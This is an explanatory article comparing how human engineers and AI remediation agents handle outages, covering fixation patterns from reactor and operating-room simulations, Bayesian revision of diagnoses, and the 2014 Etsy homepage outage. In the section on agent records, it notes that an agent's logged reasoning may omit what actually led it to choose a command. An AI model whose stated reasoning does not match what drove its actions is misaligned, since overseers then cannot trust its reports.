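# Time pressure, fatigue and cognitive fixation in people and AI agents responding to outages

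## How an outage is handled, and how people and AI agents can be compared

An outage is a period in which an online service is unavailable or badly degraded for its users. A responder works out what is wrong and changes the running system to restore service. For a long time, responders were always people. Many companies keep an engineer on call around the clock, which means that the engineer must answer alerts at any hour during an assigned period. By 2026, the large cloud companies were also selling AI agents, which run on language models, to do part or all of this work. These agents sometimes make mistakes that look much like those of hurried or tired engineers. If the causes differ, a remedy that helps a tired engineer may not help an agent.

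Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter by the engineers who keep the company's services running, gives typical response times of 5 minutes for a service that customers use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. The chapter derives the shorter limit from the downtime allowed, which is only about 13 minutes a quarter for a service that promises to be up 99.99 percent of the time.

### From alert to recovery

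Suppose an online shop sells concert tickets, and at 02:31 on a Saturday its checkout starts to fail for about a third of customers. Monitoring software detects the errors and at 02:36 sends a page, an alert that rings the on-call engineer's phone until she acknowledges it. By 02:40 she has her laptop open.

She begins with triage, judging how bad the problem is. With a third of all sales affected, it cannot wait until morning. She opens the dashboards, which plot measurements of the system. Traffic and memory use look normal, but the error rate jumps at 02:31. Then she searches the logs, the lines of text that programs write as they run, and finds repeated messages that no database connection is free. Each checkout server has a fixed number of database connections and uses one for each customer request, and some servers have none left.

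That is a symptom one layer further down, and she still needs a cause. She looks for recent changes, which Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* recommends because a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. She finds that a scheduled job switched on a weekend discount at 02:25. She thinks the discount may be making too many database queries, so she switches it off and restarts the checkout servers to load the old setting. The errors stop at 02:58. She watches the graph for 15 minutes, leaves a note for her colleagues and goes back to bed.

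On Monday a colleague discovers that the discount had only coincided with the outage. A months-old bug had left a database connection open every time a card payment timed out, and after some days a third of the servers had run out of connections. The restart cleared the stale connections, but the shop will fail again unless someone fixes the bug.

The engineer's mitigation worked even though her diagnosis was wrong. Diagnosis is working out which fault is producing the symptoms. Mitigation is any action that restores service, whether or not anyone understands the fault. Google tells engineers to mitigate a major outage first and resist the instinct to look for the root cause while users are still affected, much as a pilot in an emergency keeps the aircraft flying before troubleshooting. Engineers can divert traffic to healthy machines or switch off a subsystem.

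In practice the two activities overlap, because changing a system is also a way of learning about it. The Google chapter describes troubleshooting as a cycle of guessing and testing, and a responder can test a guess by comparing it with what the instruments show or by changing the system and watching what happens. Every mitigation is therefore also an experiment, though often a poor one. The ticket shop's engineer changed two things at once, so she could not tell from the recovery which of them had mattered. Restarting a single failing server with the discount still on would have distinguished the two explanations, but it would also have meant a few more minutes of lost sales, which she might reasonably have refused to accept. The restart she did carry out also erased the list of open connections, which was the best evidence of the real bug.

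Researchers who test AI agents also find it hard to separate the stages of an outage response. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system with injected faults, which are failures that experimenters create deliberately so that they know the true cause. An agent submits a written diagnosis, then signals when it has finished its repair, and each is judged separately. But the team criticizes an earlier benchmark for splitting each failure into isolated sub-problems, because in real work earlier evidence and actions shape later decisions.

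### What an AI remediation agent is

An AI remediation agent is a language model with tools for inspecting and changing a running system to end an outage. A language model by itself only produces text, by computing a likely continuation of the text it receives, so ordinary software carries out its commands. The software gives the model the alert and some instructions, and the model outputs a few sentences of reasoning and a command, such as a log search. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model produces its next step from the longer text. This repeats until the model outputs a final report or the software stops it. The model's context is the text it receives at each step, including its own earlier output.

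In SREGym, an agent can read measurements over time, logs, and traces (records of a single request's path through many programs). It can also issue commands to Kubernetes, the widely used software that starts, stops and restarts programs across a group of machines. With those tools, an agent could have handled the ticket shop's outage from start to finish, but it could also have made the engineer's mistake. If it had written at 02:45 that the discount was the probable cause, that sentence would have been in the text it started from at every later step.

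Such agents are in commercial use. Microsoft put its Azure SRE Agent on general sale in 2026 (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running). The company says it runs more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and that they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents. These are Microsoft's own figures, and the number of mitigations doesn't show how many of the faults anyone understood. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a DevOps Agent that starts investigating as soon as an alert arrives. The trade publication InfoQ (2026) covered its general release that spring. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, the agent first checks whether a new alert belongs to an existing investigation, then looks for a root cause and offers a mitigation plan. Customers can also use AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a set of permissions dating from June,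 to let the agent make changes that a human operator approves.

Microsoft's agent has a setting for how much it may do alone. In Review mode a person approves each change, and in Autonomous mode the agent acts at once. Both modes block commands that delete things. The documentation gives the example of an alert at 3:47 in the morning. Memory use on a server has reached 94 percent after climbing for two hours, nobody has released new code, and the agent's stored notes show that a restart fixed a similar problem before. The agent proposes a restart, a person approves it, memory use falls to 42 percent, and the agent marks the incident as resolved. The restart is a sensible mitigation, but nobody has found out why memory use was climbing, so the diagnosis stops at the same point as that of the ticket shop's engineer.

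### Fixation, fatigue and escalating intervention

Fixation is failing to revise a diagnosis or plan when the available evidence calls for revision. The ticket shop's engineer was wrong without being fixated, because nothing she saw that night contradicted her. She would have been fixated if the errors had returned at 04:00 with the discount still off and she had kept studying the discount.

Fatigue is a loss of capacity for mental work after too little sleep, a long time awake or a long stretch on one task. A responder just woken by the phone also has sleep inertia, which is impaired thinking in the minutes after waking. With a five-minute response target, the responder may have to make the first decisions during those minutes.

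Escalating intervention means moving to stronger or less reversible actions after milder ones fail. (Engineers also use "escalate" to mean calling in more people.) Moving to stronger actions is sometimes right, but it can also do damage while the cause of the outage remains hidden.

A real case shows how hard these are to judge from outside. SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, held a workshop in 2017 where each company presented a failure it had handled. In one, an internal service for building and testing software had stopped responding. The team deleted a few stale machines, and when that did not help, it killed every running machine and restarted the service. This seemed to work until the same alert fired again. The team did the same again, with partial success, and noticed errors in the system that passes messages between the service's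 parts only after this second attempt. The outside company hosting that system said it was healthy, but the team did not believe this and moved to a fresh copy, and the service recovered. The team had taken steadily stronger actions and kept to its diagnosis against the host's word, but persistence counts as fixation only when the evidence contradicts the diagnosis, and by then the error messages supported it.

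Workshop participants agreed that uncertainty and mounting consequences together create stress that can lead responders to take serious risks. They also judged any action much riskier when the cause of the outage was unknown. Responders who don't know the cause may therefore feel a stronger urge to act, even though acting is more dangerous then.

### Behaviour, cause and remedy

Someone who says that an AI agent fails "like a tired engineer" may be making one or more of three claims. The first is that both behaved the same way in a comparable situation. The second is that the same kind of process caused the behaviour. The third is that the same remedy reduces the failure in both. None of these claims implies the others, so each needs its own evidence.

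Stopping an investigation too early is a good example of how closely the behaviour of people and AI agents seems to match. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concede in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, a product launch announcement from the AI company Cognition, that agents "still stop at the first plausible root cause" and leave an engineer to tell them to dig deeper. Rachleff and colleagues also caution that a recent code release is a lead to follow up, not an explanation in itself. In the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, reports a related weakness: the models are superb at reading logs but still struggle to tell causation from correlation. The ticket shop's engineer made this error when she blamed the discount because of its timing.

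Even when a person and a model make the same mistake, the causes may differ. Google's chapter on on-call work explains hasty diagnosis in people partly through stress hormones, which push a responder from deliberate thought towards habit. For example, when an alert fires for the fourth time in a week and an outside system caused the first three, the responder is strongly tempted to blame that system again. A language model has no hormones, so this explanation cannot apply to it. The person and the model may share a more general cause, which is that both rely on what was usually true before, but almost any two mistakes share a cause if it is described generally enough. A causal claim is useful only if it is about something an experimenter can vary, such as a person's hours of sleep or a sentence in a model's context.

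Cognition's remedy is a second agent that reads the first one's recent reasoning, commands and results, and looks for faults such as dismissing contradictory measurements. Engineering teams do much the same when they ask a colleague to check a conclusion. Even if this helps both people and agents, we would learn little about what caused their errors, because a reader with no stake in the first answer can catch an error whatever its cause. Cognition reports a perfect score on a 17-fault test, but this was its own evaluation of the whole product and does not isolate the reviewer's contribution. People and models can also need different remedies for the same behaviour. Sleep helps a tired engineer but not a model, and software can delete a misleading sentence from a model's context but not from a person's memory.

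### What postmortems can and cannot show

Much of what outsiders know about real outages comes from postmortems, the accounts organisations write afterwards. According to SNAFUcatchers, one or two people collect machine logs and chat histories and interview those involved. Days or weeks later, a meeting of about an hour fills in the gaps, including what people remember thinking. Such an account is good evidence of which commands someone ran and when. It is weaker on two things that matter for studying fixation: conversations across a desk, which nobody routinely records, and dead ends, which are hard to list in full when the organisers compress the story.

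The organisation that failed also writes the postmortem. The consortium found that postmortems of costly failures could become scripted events with carefully vetted statements, and it called the versions released to the public "pale and stale". Even internal reviews rarely covered staffing or the pressure to deliver. These observations come from a workshop of about twenty people and weeks of visits to the same few companies, so they may not hold everywhere. Still, when a postmortem does not mention tiredness, a reader cannot infer that everyone was rested. Hardly any postmortems include measurements of a responder's sleep, stress or attention.

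The writers also know how the outage ended, which exposes them to hindsight bias, or judging a past decision by an outcome the decision-maker could not know. On Monday the ticket shop's leaking connections look obvious and the engineer looks careless, but at 02:50 on Saturday she had one recent change, a plausible link from it to the database, and failures for a third of her customers. If the discount had caused the outage, the same hurried double change would look decisive. SNAFUcatchers noticed a related unfairness in how readily people criticise a costly precaution afterwards, especially when it succeeds, because the disaster it prevented never appears in the account. The "available evidence" in the definition of fixation therefore has to mean evidence the responder could reach at the time.

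Agents leave a fuller record than people do. An operator can save the whole context, and Microsoft's product logs each action with its time, trigger and result, so it is easier to establish what an agent did than what an engineer did. The record does not establish why the agent acted, because the model also generated the reasoning in the context, and that reasoning may omit what led it to choose a command.

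## Fixation in simulated control-room and operating-room emergencies

Researchers developed the idea of fixation by watching reactor crews and doctors handle emergencies, many of them simulated. In a nuclear plant's training simulator, a crew works in a copy of its control room while a computer calculates how the reactor would respond. The experimenter chooses the fault, so an observer knows from the start what is wrong and can see when the crew first had enough evidence to diagnose it. The writer of a postmortem has to reconstruct both.

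### Reactor crews and wrong diagnoses

In the early 1980s David Woods, a researcher at the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, analysed how nuclear crews had handled simulated emergencies. Sometimes the operators had a sound plan but made an error in carrying it out, such as turning the wrong switch or skipping a step. Other times they misdiagnosed the state of the plant. Crews caught many of their own errors of execution, but they rarely corrected a misdiagnosis without help from someone else. *Cognitive Environment Simulation* (Woods, Roth and Pople, 1987) later described fixation as a major form of human error in studies of nuclear plants.

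An operator who turns the wrong switch has a good chance of noticing, because the plant does something he did not intend. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes similar findings about pilots, who misread instruments and moved the wrong controls relatively often, especially when busy, but often noticed before any harm followed. A crew that has misdiagnosed the problem lacks this cue, because it can carry out the wrong plan exactly as intended.

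Nuclear plants have backup systems of different designs so that one breakdown cannot disable them all. But a crew that misdiagnoses the plant's condition may deliberately switch off one backup after another, as Woods, Roth and Pople note operators did at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

In *Nuclear power plant operator errors during simulator training*, Norros and Sammatti put crews through two simulated leaks, the second harder than the first. Eight crews made 57 errors in the first leak, about 7 per crew, and twelve crews made 155 in the second, about 13 per crew. Most of the errors were in deciding what to do and in doing it. These counts can mislead because the method did not grade errors by how much they mattered, and a single wrong diagnosis could lead to several wrong decisions.

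Woods, Roth and Pople describe a set of readings that should make a crew reconsider its diagnosis. The water level in a reactor's cooling circuit is falling, the pressure is slowly dropping, and the pumps that top up the circuit are running very hard. A leak from the circuit would explain all of this. Then the level and pressure stop falling. The crew has closed the line that normally draws water off, yet the flow meter on the pumps still shows an extremely high reading. The crew now has to consider that the pipe from the pumps may have broken beyond the meter, so that water passes the meter but escapes before it reaches the reactor. The first diagnosis was reasonable when the crew made it, but they may fail to revisit it when the later readings arrive.

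Those readings matter because they are unexpected, which is different from being abnormal. Woods, Roth and Pople illustrate the difference with the water level in a steam generator, where the reactor's heat boils water. The level always drops for a while after a reactor shuts down, so a low reading then is abnormal but expected, and operators can sensibly ignore the alarm. A normal reading at that point would be unexpected. Similarly, an engineer in an outage may have a screen full of red graphs that her diagnosis predicts, while the graph that should change her mind may look healthy.

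### Three patterns of fixation

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) sets two conditions for calling behavior fixation. The person or team must persist with a judgment or course of action over some time, and cues that could have led them to revise it must have been at least potentially available. The second condition separates fixation from simple ignorance.

Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, describe a case that seems better explained by ignorance, or at least by knowledge that did not come to mind, than by fixation. A patient with heart failure needed emergency surgery for a blood clot in his arm. Patients with heart failure often carry too much fluid, and the anaesthetist treated him as if he did. But the patient's very high blood sugar and an earlier dose of a drug that increases urination had left him with too little. The anaesthetist had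 these facts but apparently did not connect them. An outsider can't easily tell whether he clung to a belief or never saw a reason to question it.

De Keyser and Woods (1990), in *Fixation Errors*, described three patterns of behaviour in fixated people. In the first, called "this and nothing else", the responder is stuck on one goal or strategy and keeps repeating the same action or checking the same reading. He often notices that nothing is improving, but he does not change his approach. The ticket shop's engineer would have shown this pattern if the errors had kept coming back and she had restarted the servers and reread the discount's settings each time. The repetition makes this pattern the easiest of the three to spot.

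In "everything but this", the responder moves quickly between many ideas but never considers the right one. Woods and colleagues report a similar case from a real operating room. During heart surgery, a doctor set up a pump to deliver a drug that lowers blood pressure. The way the pump was assembled would have let the drug run freely, but a closed valve in the tubing held it back. The pump sounded an alarm because it detected no flow. The doctor opened the valve, and the drug poured into the patient. The pump counted separate drops and could not recognise a continuous stream, so it gave the same alarm again.

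The patient's blood pressure was already falling when the doctor pressed the pump button marked "off", which cut the power but did not stop the fluid from flowing. The team looked for the cause, saw that the pump was off, and ruled the pump out. A metal shield hid the shrinking bag of fluid. The team noticed that the bag was nearly empty only when someone went to hang a different drug on the same stand.

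The patient suffered no lasting harm because the doctors had meanwhile given drugs that raise blood pressure, the right treatment for an overdose they did not know about. In outage terms, they mitigated the problem without diagnosing it. Woods and colleagues praise the doctors for turning from the search for a cause to the immediate danger. They use the case to illustrate how attention works under pressure and do not label it a fixation. The team's reasoning was sound given what "off" seemed to mean, and the pump's displays supported it.

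The remaining pattern, "everything is OK", involves no obvious activity. The responder explains away each sign of trouble as the signs accumulate. Automatic systems can make this more likely by hiding how bad things are. Woods and colleagues describe incidents in which automation compensates for a growing fault until it runs out of capacity, and the system then collapses quickly. Suppose the ticket shop had software that replaced failing servers automatically. It might replace one server an hour, then four, then ten, while sales continued as normal. An engineer who had dismissed the replacements as routine would think the outage began when the last healthy server failed.

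The names of the patterns are easy to mix up. In *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control* (Johnson, ed., 2002), the Delft engineers Van der Vlugt and Wieringa use "this and nothing else" for the jumping about and "everything but this" for the repetition, the reverse of what Woods and colleagues report. The behaviours are more useful than the labels because they call for different help. Someone who keeps repeating an action needs a reason to give up a theory, while someone who has never thought of the right theory needs to be told it.

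### How far a belief should move

An example with invented numbers shows how to revise a diagnosis. Suppose the ticket shop's engineer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the discount caused the outage and a 20 percent chance that a leak of database connections did. For simplicity, assume there are no other possible causes. She then finds a graph showing that the number of open connections climbed steadily for three days before the discount began. She judges that she would see such a graph in 5 percent of outages caused by a discount and 50 percent of those caused by a leak, so the graph is ten times more likely if a leak caused the outage.

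Of 100 outages that look like hers, a discount would cause 80 and a leak would cause 20. The climbing graph would appear in 4 of the discount outages and 10 of the leak outages. Since she has seen the graph, her outage must be one of those 14, and the discount caused only 4 of them, or about 29 percent. She had favored the discount as the explanation, but the graph should have made her consider the leak more likely.

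The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of the discount over the leak. If the evidence is ten times more likely under the leak, we multiply the leak's side by ten, which gives 4 to 10. Statisticians call this Bayes' rule.

If the engineer looks at the graph, understands it, and still thinks the discount is 80 percent likely to be the cause, she is fixated. Keeping the discount on her list would not by itself make her fixated. It still has a 29 percent chance of being the cause, and if she could test it in ten seconds but would need an hour to test the leak, she should probably test the discount first. An observer who saw her reopen the discount's settings might easily mistake this for fixation.

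Weaker evidence would justify more persistence. If the graph were only twice as likely under a leak as under the discount, the odds favoring the discount would fall from 4:1 to 2:1, leaving it 67 percent likely. Given her starting beliefs, she should change her leading diagnosis only if the evidence is more than four times as likely under the rival.

The graph could also be wrong. Woods and colleagues point out that false alarms are frequent in many control rooms, and that a good diagnostician has to give some of the evidence less weight. Suppose faulty monitoring software draws such a climb a fifth of the time, whatever the connections are doing. The engineer would then see the graph in 24 percent of outages caused by a discount and 60 percent of those caused by a leak. The graph is now only two and a half times as likely under a leak as under a discount, and the discount is still the more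 likely cause, at a little over 60 percent. An engineer who knows her monitoring is unreliable can reasonably keep a diagnosis that a newcomer would drop.

Persistence becomes dangerous when contrary evidence arrives in small pieces. In a garden-path problem, strong early cues point to a plausible wrong answer and weaker later cues point to the right one. Suppose the engineer is 80 percent confident in the discount, then meets three separate clues, each twice as likely under a leak as under a discount. Her confidence should fall to 67 percent, then 50, then 33. But if she considers each clue on its own, she will correctly judge each one too weak to overturn an 80 percent belief and never change her mind, even though the three clues together are eight times as likely under the leak.

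Woods and colleagues argue that people go wrong on such problems because they apply a method that usually works to a case it does not suit. The arithmetic partly supports this fairly charitable reading. Setting aside one weak clue is good practice, but the engineer mistakenly goes back to 80 percent each time, ignoring the earlier clues.

This arithmetic doesn't help with "everything but this". The example allowed for only two causes, and the right one was on the list. In the operating room, the doctors had ruled out the pump because they thought it was "off", so they couldn't have found the cause by weighing the remaining possibilities, however carefully. They had to question a fact they thought they had already checked.

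People may also delay acting on what they believe, especially when an action is hard to undo. After an explosion on the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, oxygen pressure kept falling, and the controllers on the ground advised closing a valve on one of its fuel cells, which supplied electrical power. They had already shut down another cell, so closing this valve would cost the main craft two-thirds of its power supply, even if they later found a way to restore the oxygen. The flight director, Glynn Lunney, asked whether the pressure might be levelling out and whether they were sure, and had a controller poll his support team one last time before he agreed. He later called this stalling, and Woods and colleagues recount that he wanted to avoid a serious mistake that would make things worse. Lunney was still asking for evidence that could change his mind, and he acted when the evidence consistently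 supported closing the valve, though a delay like this looks like fixation from outside.

### Too much persistence and too little

Responders can also go wrong by dropping each idea at the first sign of trouble. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner used the term "thematic vagabonding" for jumping from one thread of a problem to another without finishing any of them. Woods and colleagues describe a simulated flight in which crews faced several interacting problems, each with its own written procedure. The less effective crews traded one problem for another and did not prepare for what would come next, while the more effective crews kept track of how the problems affected each other.

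*The Dynamics of Action-Oriented Problem Solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009) examines how doctors diagnosed a problem in a simulated anaesthesia emergency. Some fixated on one diagnosis. Others jumped between diagnoses before finding out whether any of them was right, and others produced few ideas and tried little. The doctors who adapted committed to a plausible diagnosis, treated the patient for it, and moved on to another when the treatment did not work.

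Rudolph and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain how the same basic process could produce such different behaviour. In an emergency, much of the useful information comes from treating the patient and seeing what happens, so a doctor has to believe in a diagnosis long enough to carry out the steps that test it. As she does so, other diagnoses come to seem more plausible because she thinks about them and new signs appear. If her confidence in the first diagnosis reinforces itself too strongly, she interprets every sign as support for it, and no alternative ever seems as plausible. She can also switch diagnoses before completing a test, and so learn little about any of them, if the alternatives become plausible too quickly.

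Their model implies that some bias in favour of one's current theory is useful because it gives people time to test it, though psychologists mostly treat this bias as a fault. So telling responders to "keep an open mind" may help someone who is fixated and harm someone who is already jumping between theories. A model can show that this mechanism is enough to produce the different behaviours, but not that it explains any particular doctor's behaviour. Other causes, such as sleep loss, can also stop people from revising a plan.

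Woods, Roth and Pople found a similar trade-off when they built a computer program that simulated how nuclear operators decide what to do. The program was meant to help regulators look for situations where people were likely to make mistakes. The team considered several ways for it to start explaining a set of surprising readings. It could assume that one fault explained them all, which would make it severely prone to fixation. It could start with a single fault and consider several only if that failed, which would still leave it liable to fixate. Or it could start with a separate explanation for each reading and try to merge them, which would resist fixation but take extra work even when the answer was simple.

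That extra work is a drawback when time is short. Woods, Roth and Pople note that a problem-solver can err by committing to an explanation on too little evidence, or by waiting too long for more. An engineer who investigated a burst of a hundred alerts one by one, instead of blaming a single fault, would resist fixation well, but the shop might lose a night's sales in the meantime.

### Why a newcomer often sees the error

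In the accounts that Woods and colleagues collected, fixated people seldom freed themselves. A 1987 review by Woods and others, which combined several studies of simulated and actual nuclear emergencies, found that those who corrected a wrong view of the plant were mainly other crew members who came to the situation fresh. Woods and colleagues conclude that breaking an individual or a team out of a fixation usually takes a person with a fresh point of view.

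They attribute fixation partly to early events, which make certain knowledge seem relevant. That knowledge then affects how a person interprets everything that comes later. Someone who walks in at 03:30 has not spent an hour thinking about discounts. The newcomer may also see all three small clues together and notice that they point the same way, whereas the engineer met them 20 minutes apart and set each one aside. Having no earlier decision to defend may help the newcomer too, although that is harder to demonstrate.

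This evidence is useful, but it covers only who made the correction when one happened. It doesn't show how often a newcomer agreed with a wrong diagnosis or talked a crew out of a correct one. Newcomers also tend to arrive late, when there is more to see, so some of their success may come from timing. A stronger test would send a newcomer to some crews at a fixed moment, leave other crews alone with the same fault, and compare how many crews in each group recovered.

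How the newcomer is briefed probably matters too. If the engineer tells her colleague, "the discount broke the database, help me find out how", she passes on her diagnosis along with the facts. Woods and colleagues list several arrangements people have tried, including adding someone with a different background, having team members form their views separately, and appointing a person to argue against the group's conclusion. They say these may reduce fixation in principle. To get a separate view, a team could show a newcomer the graphs before explaining the current theory.

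A colleague who sees the error may still be unable to correct it, because the fixated person may not listen. De Keyser and Woods observed fixated operators rejecting advice and ignoring weak alarms, as Van der Vlugt and Wieringa report. Van der Vlugt and Wieringa complain that most remedies, such as training and better displays, aim to prevent future fixation and do little for a pilot who is already fixated. Their suggestion draws on the psychologist Paul Watzlawick, who held that people can change their behaviour only when they realise what effect it is having. On this view, a colleague should start by working out why the behaviour makes sense to the person doing it.

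That is sensible advice for any difficult conversation, but Van der Vlugt and Wieringa offer it as a starting point for research and do not test it. They acknowledge that Watzlawick's methods worked over days, weeks or even years. Control-room operators may have only minutes, so in an outage a newcomer with access to the system might do better to check the rival explanation herself instead of arguing.

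### The objection from hindsight

Woods and colleagues remark that once someone points out the correct diagnosis, it seems obvious even to the people who were fixated. This raises the possibility that we call persistence "fixation" only when the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, and would otherwise call the same behaviour determination.

Van der Vlugt and Wieringa argue that the three behaviour patterns cannot establish fixation by themselves, because whether the label applies depends on the observer's view of the situation. For example, a pilot who does nothing while all is well is behaving normally, but if he does nothing while an engine is failing, we say that he is fixated on "everything is OK". Cook and Woods make a broader complaint about the term "human error". They regard it as a social judgment that people rarely make until something has gone wrong or nearly has, and that tends to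 end an investigation just when it should begin.

Using simulators addresses much of this objection. The experimenter chooses the fault beforehand, so the correct diagnosis does not depend on how the session ends. The recording shows which readings were displayed and when. A crew that recovered by luck, as the ticket shop's engineer did, would still count as having misdiagnosed the fault, and a crew that persisted with an unpopular but correct theory would not count as fixated.

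The simulator does not settle when the evidence became strong enough to demand a change of mind. Woods and colleagues admit this in a note to their definition, where they warn of a great danger of hindsight bias in deciding which cue "should" have alerted someone. An experimenter who knows that the pipe is broken beyond the flow meter will find the meter's reading very telling, but to the crew it was one of dozens of readings, and the meter might have been faulty.

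Experimenters can rely less on their own knowledge of the answer if they write down before the session which reading should prompt a new diagnosis, and why, and then run many crews through the same fault. If most crews change their minds within a few minutes of that reading and one does not, the experimenters can compare that crew with the others. If no crew changes its mind, the reading was probably less clear than the experimenters thought, and the problem may lie in the display.

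Simulated emergencies also differ from real ones in ways that could bias the results in either direction. A crew in a simulator expects something to break, which should make it quicker to suspect trouble. It also knows that nobody will be hurt, so it may give up a theory more easily than a crew that has already shut down a real reactor because of it. Woods and colleagues note that people most easily lose track of a situation when a complicated problem is changing fast, and that these conditions are extraordinarily difficult to reproduce convincingly in a laboratory. The simulator studies are therefore better evidence that trained people fixate, and that colleagues can help them abandon a wrong theory, than of how often fixation happens at work.

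## The Etsy outage of December 2014: how engineers diagnose under time pressure

*Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015), a master's thesis at Lund University, examines how engineers diagnosed a real outage at Etsy, an online marketplace where people sell goods from their own small shops. Unlike the faults in the simulator studies, this one was not chosen by an experimenter. Allspaw wanted to find the rules of thumb that responders use when they don't have time for a complete search for the cause.

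Engineers responding to an outage have little time because every minute of it costs money. Surfing Complexity's *dear researchers* (2026) describes two other difficulties alongside time pressure. The severity of an outage can change quickly, which changes how drastic an action responders will accept. And nobody understands the whole system, because separate teams own its parts.

### From the first reports to the cause

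The outage happened on 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season. At 1:00 pm Etsy's homepage team was in a conference room, starting a lunchtime session about the page's personalised feed. At 1:06 reports began to arrive that the feed was failing. The homepage was having trouble loading, and customers saw a generic list of popular items instead of their personalised feed. Five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers worked on the problem, mostly through shared chat channels, according to Adrian Colyer's summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020).

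Nobody had released new code or altered the network just before the trouble began, so it had no obvious cause. Early on, one infrastructure engineer asked whether a "frozen" shop, one that had closed on the site, was responsible. Another suspected Varnish, software that stores copies of web responses so that the servers need not produce them again. The thesis's map of the engineers' guesses also includes changes to the network, to the database and to the load balancers that spread requests across servers. The release engineer J. Paul Reed's slides for a conference talk on the case, *Whispers in Chaos* (2018), reproduce the map.

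At 1:18 someone noticed that the request for the homepage sidebar's contents had become far slower. A minute later the team was discussing whether to turn the sidebar off. Etsy had built a setting for this situation that would remove the sidebar and leave the rest of the page intact. Once the others agreed, a product engineer began to change the setting. At 1:21 an infrastructure engineer posted a log line showing that a sidebar request had failed with code 400, which meant the receiving program had rejected it as invalid.

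By 1:24 the team was asking whether the shop featured on the homepage was at fault, but that shop loaded normally. At 1:32 the engineers traced the errors to requests about a different shop, which had closed. At 1:36 they found that the homepage was requesting the closed shop's details because the sidebar had a section called "more from the blog", and the shop belonged to an Etsy employee who had written an article for the company's blog.

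About four minutes later the team brought in a colleague who looked after the blog's infrastructure, and they decided to take the article down. Between 2:00 and 2:15 they restored the sidebar without its blog section and allowed code releases again, which they had stopped during the outage. Finding the cause had taken half an hour, and restoring most of the page had taken a little over an hour.

One closed shop could slow the homepage because Etsy's system stored copies of shops' details but not of errors. Normally, the first customer's page fetched a shop's details and later pages used the stored copy, so ten thousand page views might need only one request. The closed shop produced an error every time, so each page view made a new request. The team left the blog section off overnight while engineers changed the code to store errors too.

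The engineers decided to turn off the sidebar before they knew any of this. Colyer reports that nearly all their activity went into limiting the damage and stabilizing the site, rather than straight into a full recovery. They put mitigation ahead of diagnosis but kept searching the logs in the meantime.

### How Allspaw retraced the hour

Allspaw used a method called process tracing to try to reconstruct what each person saw, expected and intended as events unfolded. He collected the chat transcripts, the alerts, the times of code changes, and logs of which graphs each engineer had opened. Then he interviewed the engineers, using the records to prompt their memories. Ordinary postmortems seldom establish which graph an engineer was looking at when she made a guess.

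He sorted what people did into diagnosis, coordination with each other, and managing the disturbance. On his map of their guesses, he separated stated hypotheses from observations shared with the group. The number of hypotheses depends on how finely one divides them. Colyer gives five, while the map has about a dozen labels, some of them refinements of others. The map covers only guesses that people typed or later remembered, so it could miss a right answer that an engineer silently considered and dismissed.

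The interviews also showed why Allspaw needed the records. In Reed's talk, *Whispers in the Chaos*, the engineer who had suspected Varnish is called Alice. When Allspaw asked whether she remembered the outage, she said yes, that was when they had the Varnish problem. Reed presents this as a false memory, which is a little unfair to her. A later guess on the map, that Varnish was not storing the error responses, is close to the mechanism the team found, although the queues she had first suspected were not the problem.

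### Four rules of thumb

The engineers first looked for a recent software change that matched the problem, as Google also recommends. This saves time only if recent changes cause enough of the outages. As an invented example, suppose a team can check recent changes in 5 minutes, while a wide search takes 30 minutes and always finds the cause. If recent changes cause half of all outages, checking them first takes the team 20 minutes on average, because it spends 5 minutes every time and another 30 half the time. If they cause only one outage in ten, the average rises to 32 minutes, and the team would do better to start with the wide search. The two approaches take the same time on average when recent changes cause one outage in six.

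That calculation assumes the check gives a clear answer. At a company that releases new code every half hour, every outage begins within half an hour of a release, whatever caused it. The timing is then almost no evidence of the cause, and a responder who trusts it will blame changes that didn't cause the outage, as the ticket shop's engineer did with the discount.

Etsy's engineers faced the opposite difficulty. Reed points out that the site had changed when someone published a blog post, but nobody thought a blog post could slow the site. If the engineers had searched only the software releases, they would have ruled out every recent release and missed the post.

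When no software change fits, responders widen the search to anything they can imagine. Reed compares this to searching many branches of a tree shallowly before going deep into one. This is the right approach when the cause lies outside what the responders usually deal with, and it suits a team because one person can check the network while another looks at the database. A lone engineer at night has to check them in turn and may leave each one before learning anything from it, which Dörner calls thematic vagabonding. The search is also limited to causes people can think of. Etsy's responders considered the blog because someone traced the errors back to it.

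Allspaw writes in the abstract of his thesis that the engineers followed whichever explanation came to mind most easily, because the symptoms matched either a difficult past outage or a recent one. Alice suspected Varnish because Etsy had been having trouble with its queues for six weeks. The engineer who suspected a frozen shop, whom Reed calls Bob, had worked on a costly outage involving one in his first few months at Etsy, two or three years earlier. He had checked for frozen shops ever since, sometimes with success. This time he raised the idea with little evidence and few colleagues took it up, but he kept to it and turned out to be right.

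Following the memory that comes to mind most easily saves time when faults recur, which they often do because companies don't always repair the underlying weakness. It misleads engineers when a new fault produces a familiar symptom, such as a slow page, which can have dozens of causes. Reed adds that engineers also use these comparisons to rule causes out, so if the database looks the way it does on a good day, they can drop it and return to the wider search. This makes the rule safer, provided that someone makes the comparison.

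Allspaw calls this kind of reasoning abduction, which means going from observations to an explanation that would account for them. A blocked queue and a closed shop would both account for a slow page, so no one could tell from the slowness alone whether Alice's or Bob's explanation was right. The log line with the code 400 was much better evidence, because a blocked queue delays a request but gives the receiving program no reason to reject it as invalid.

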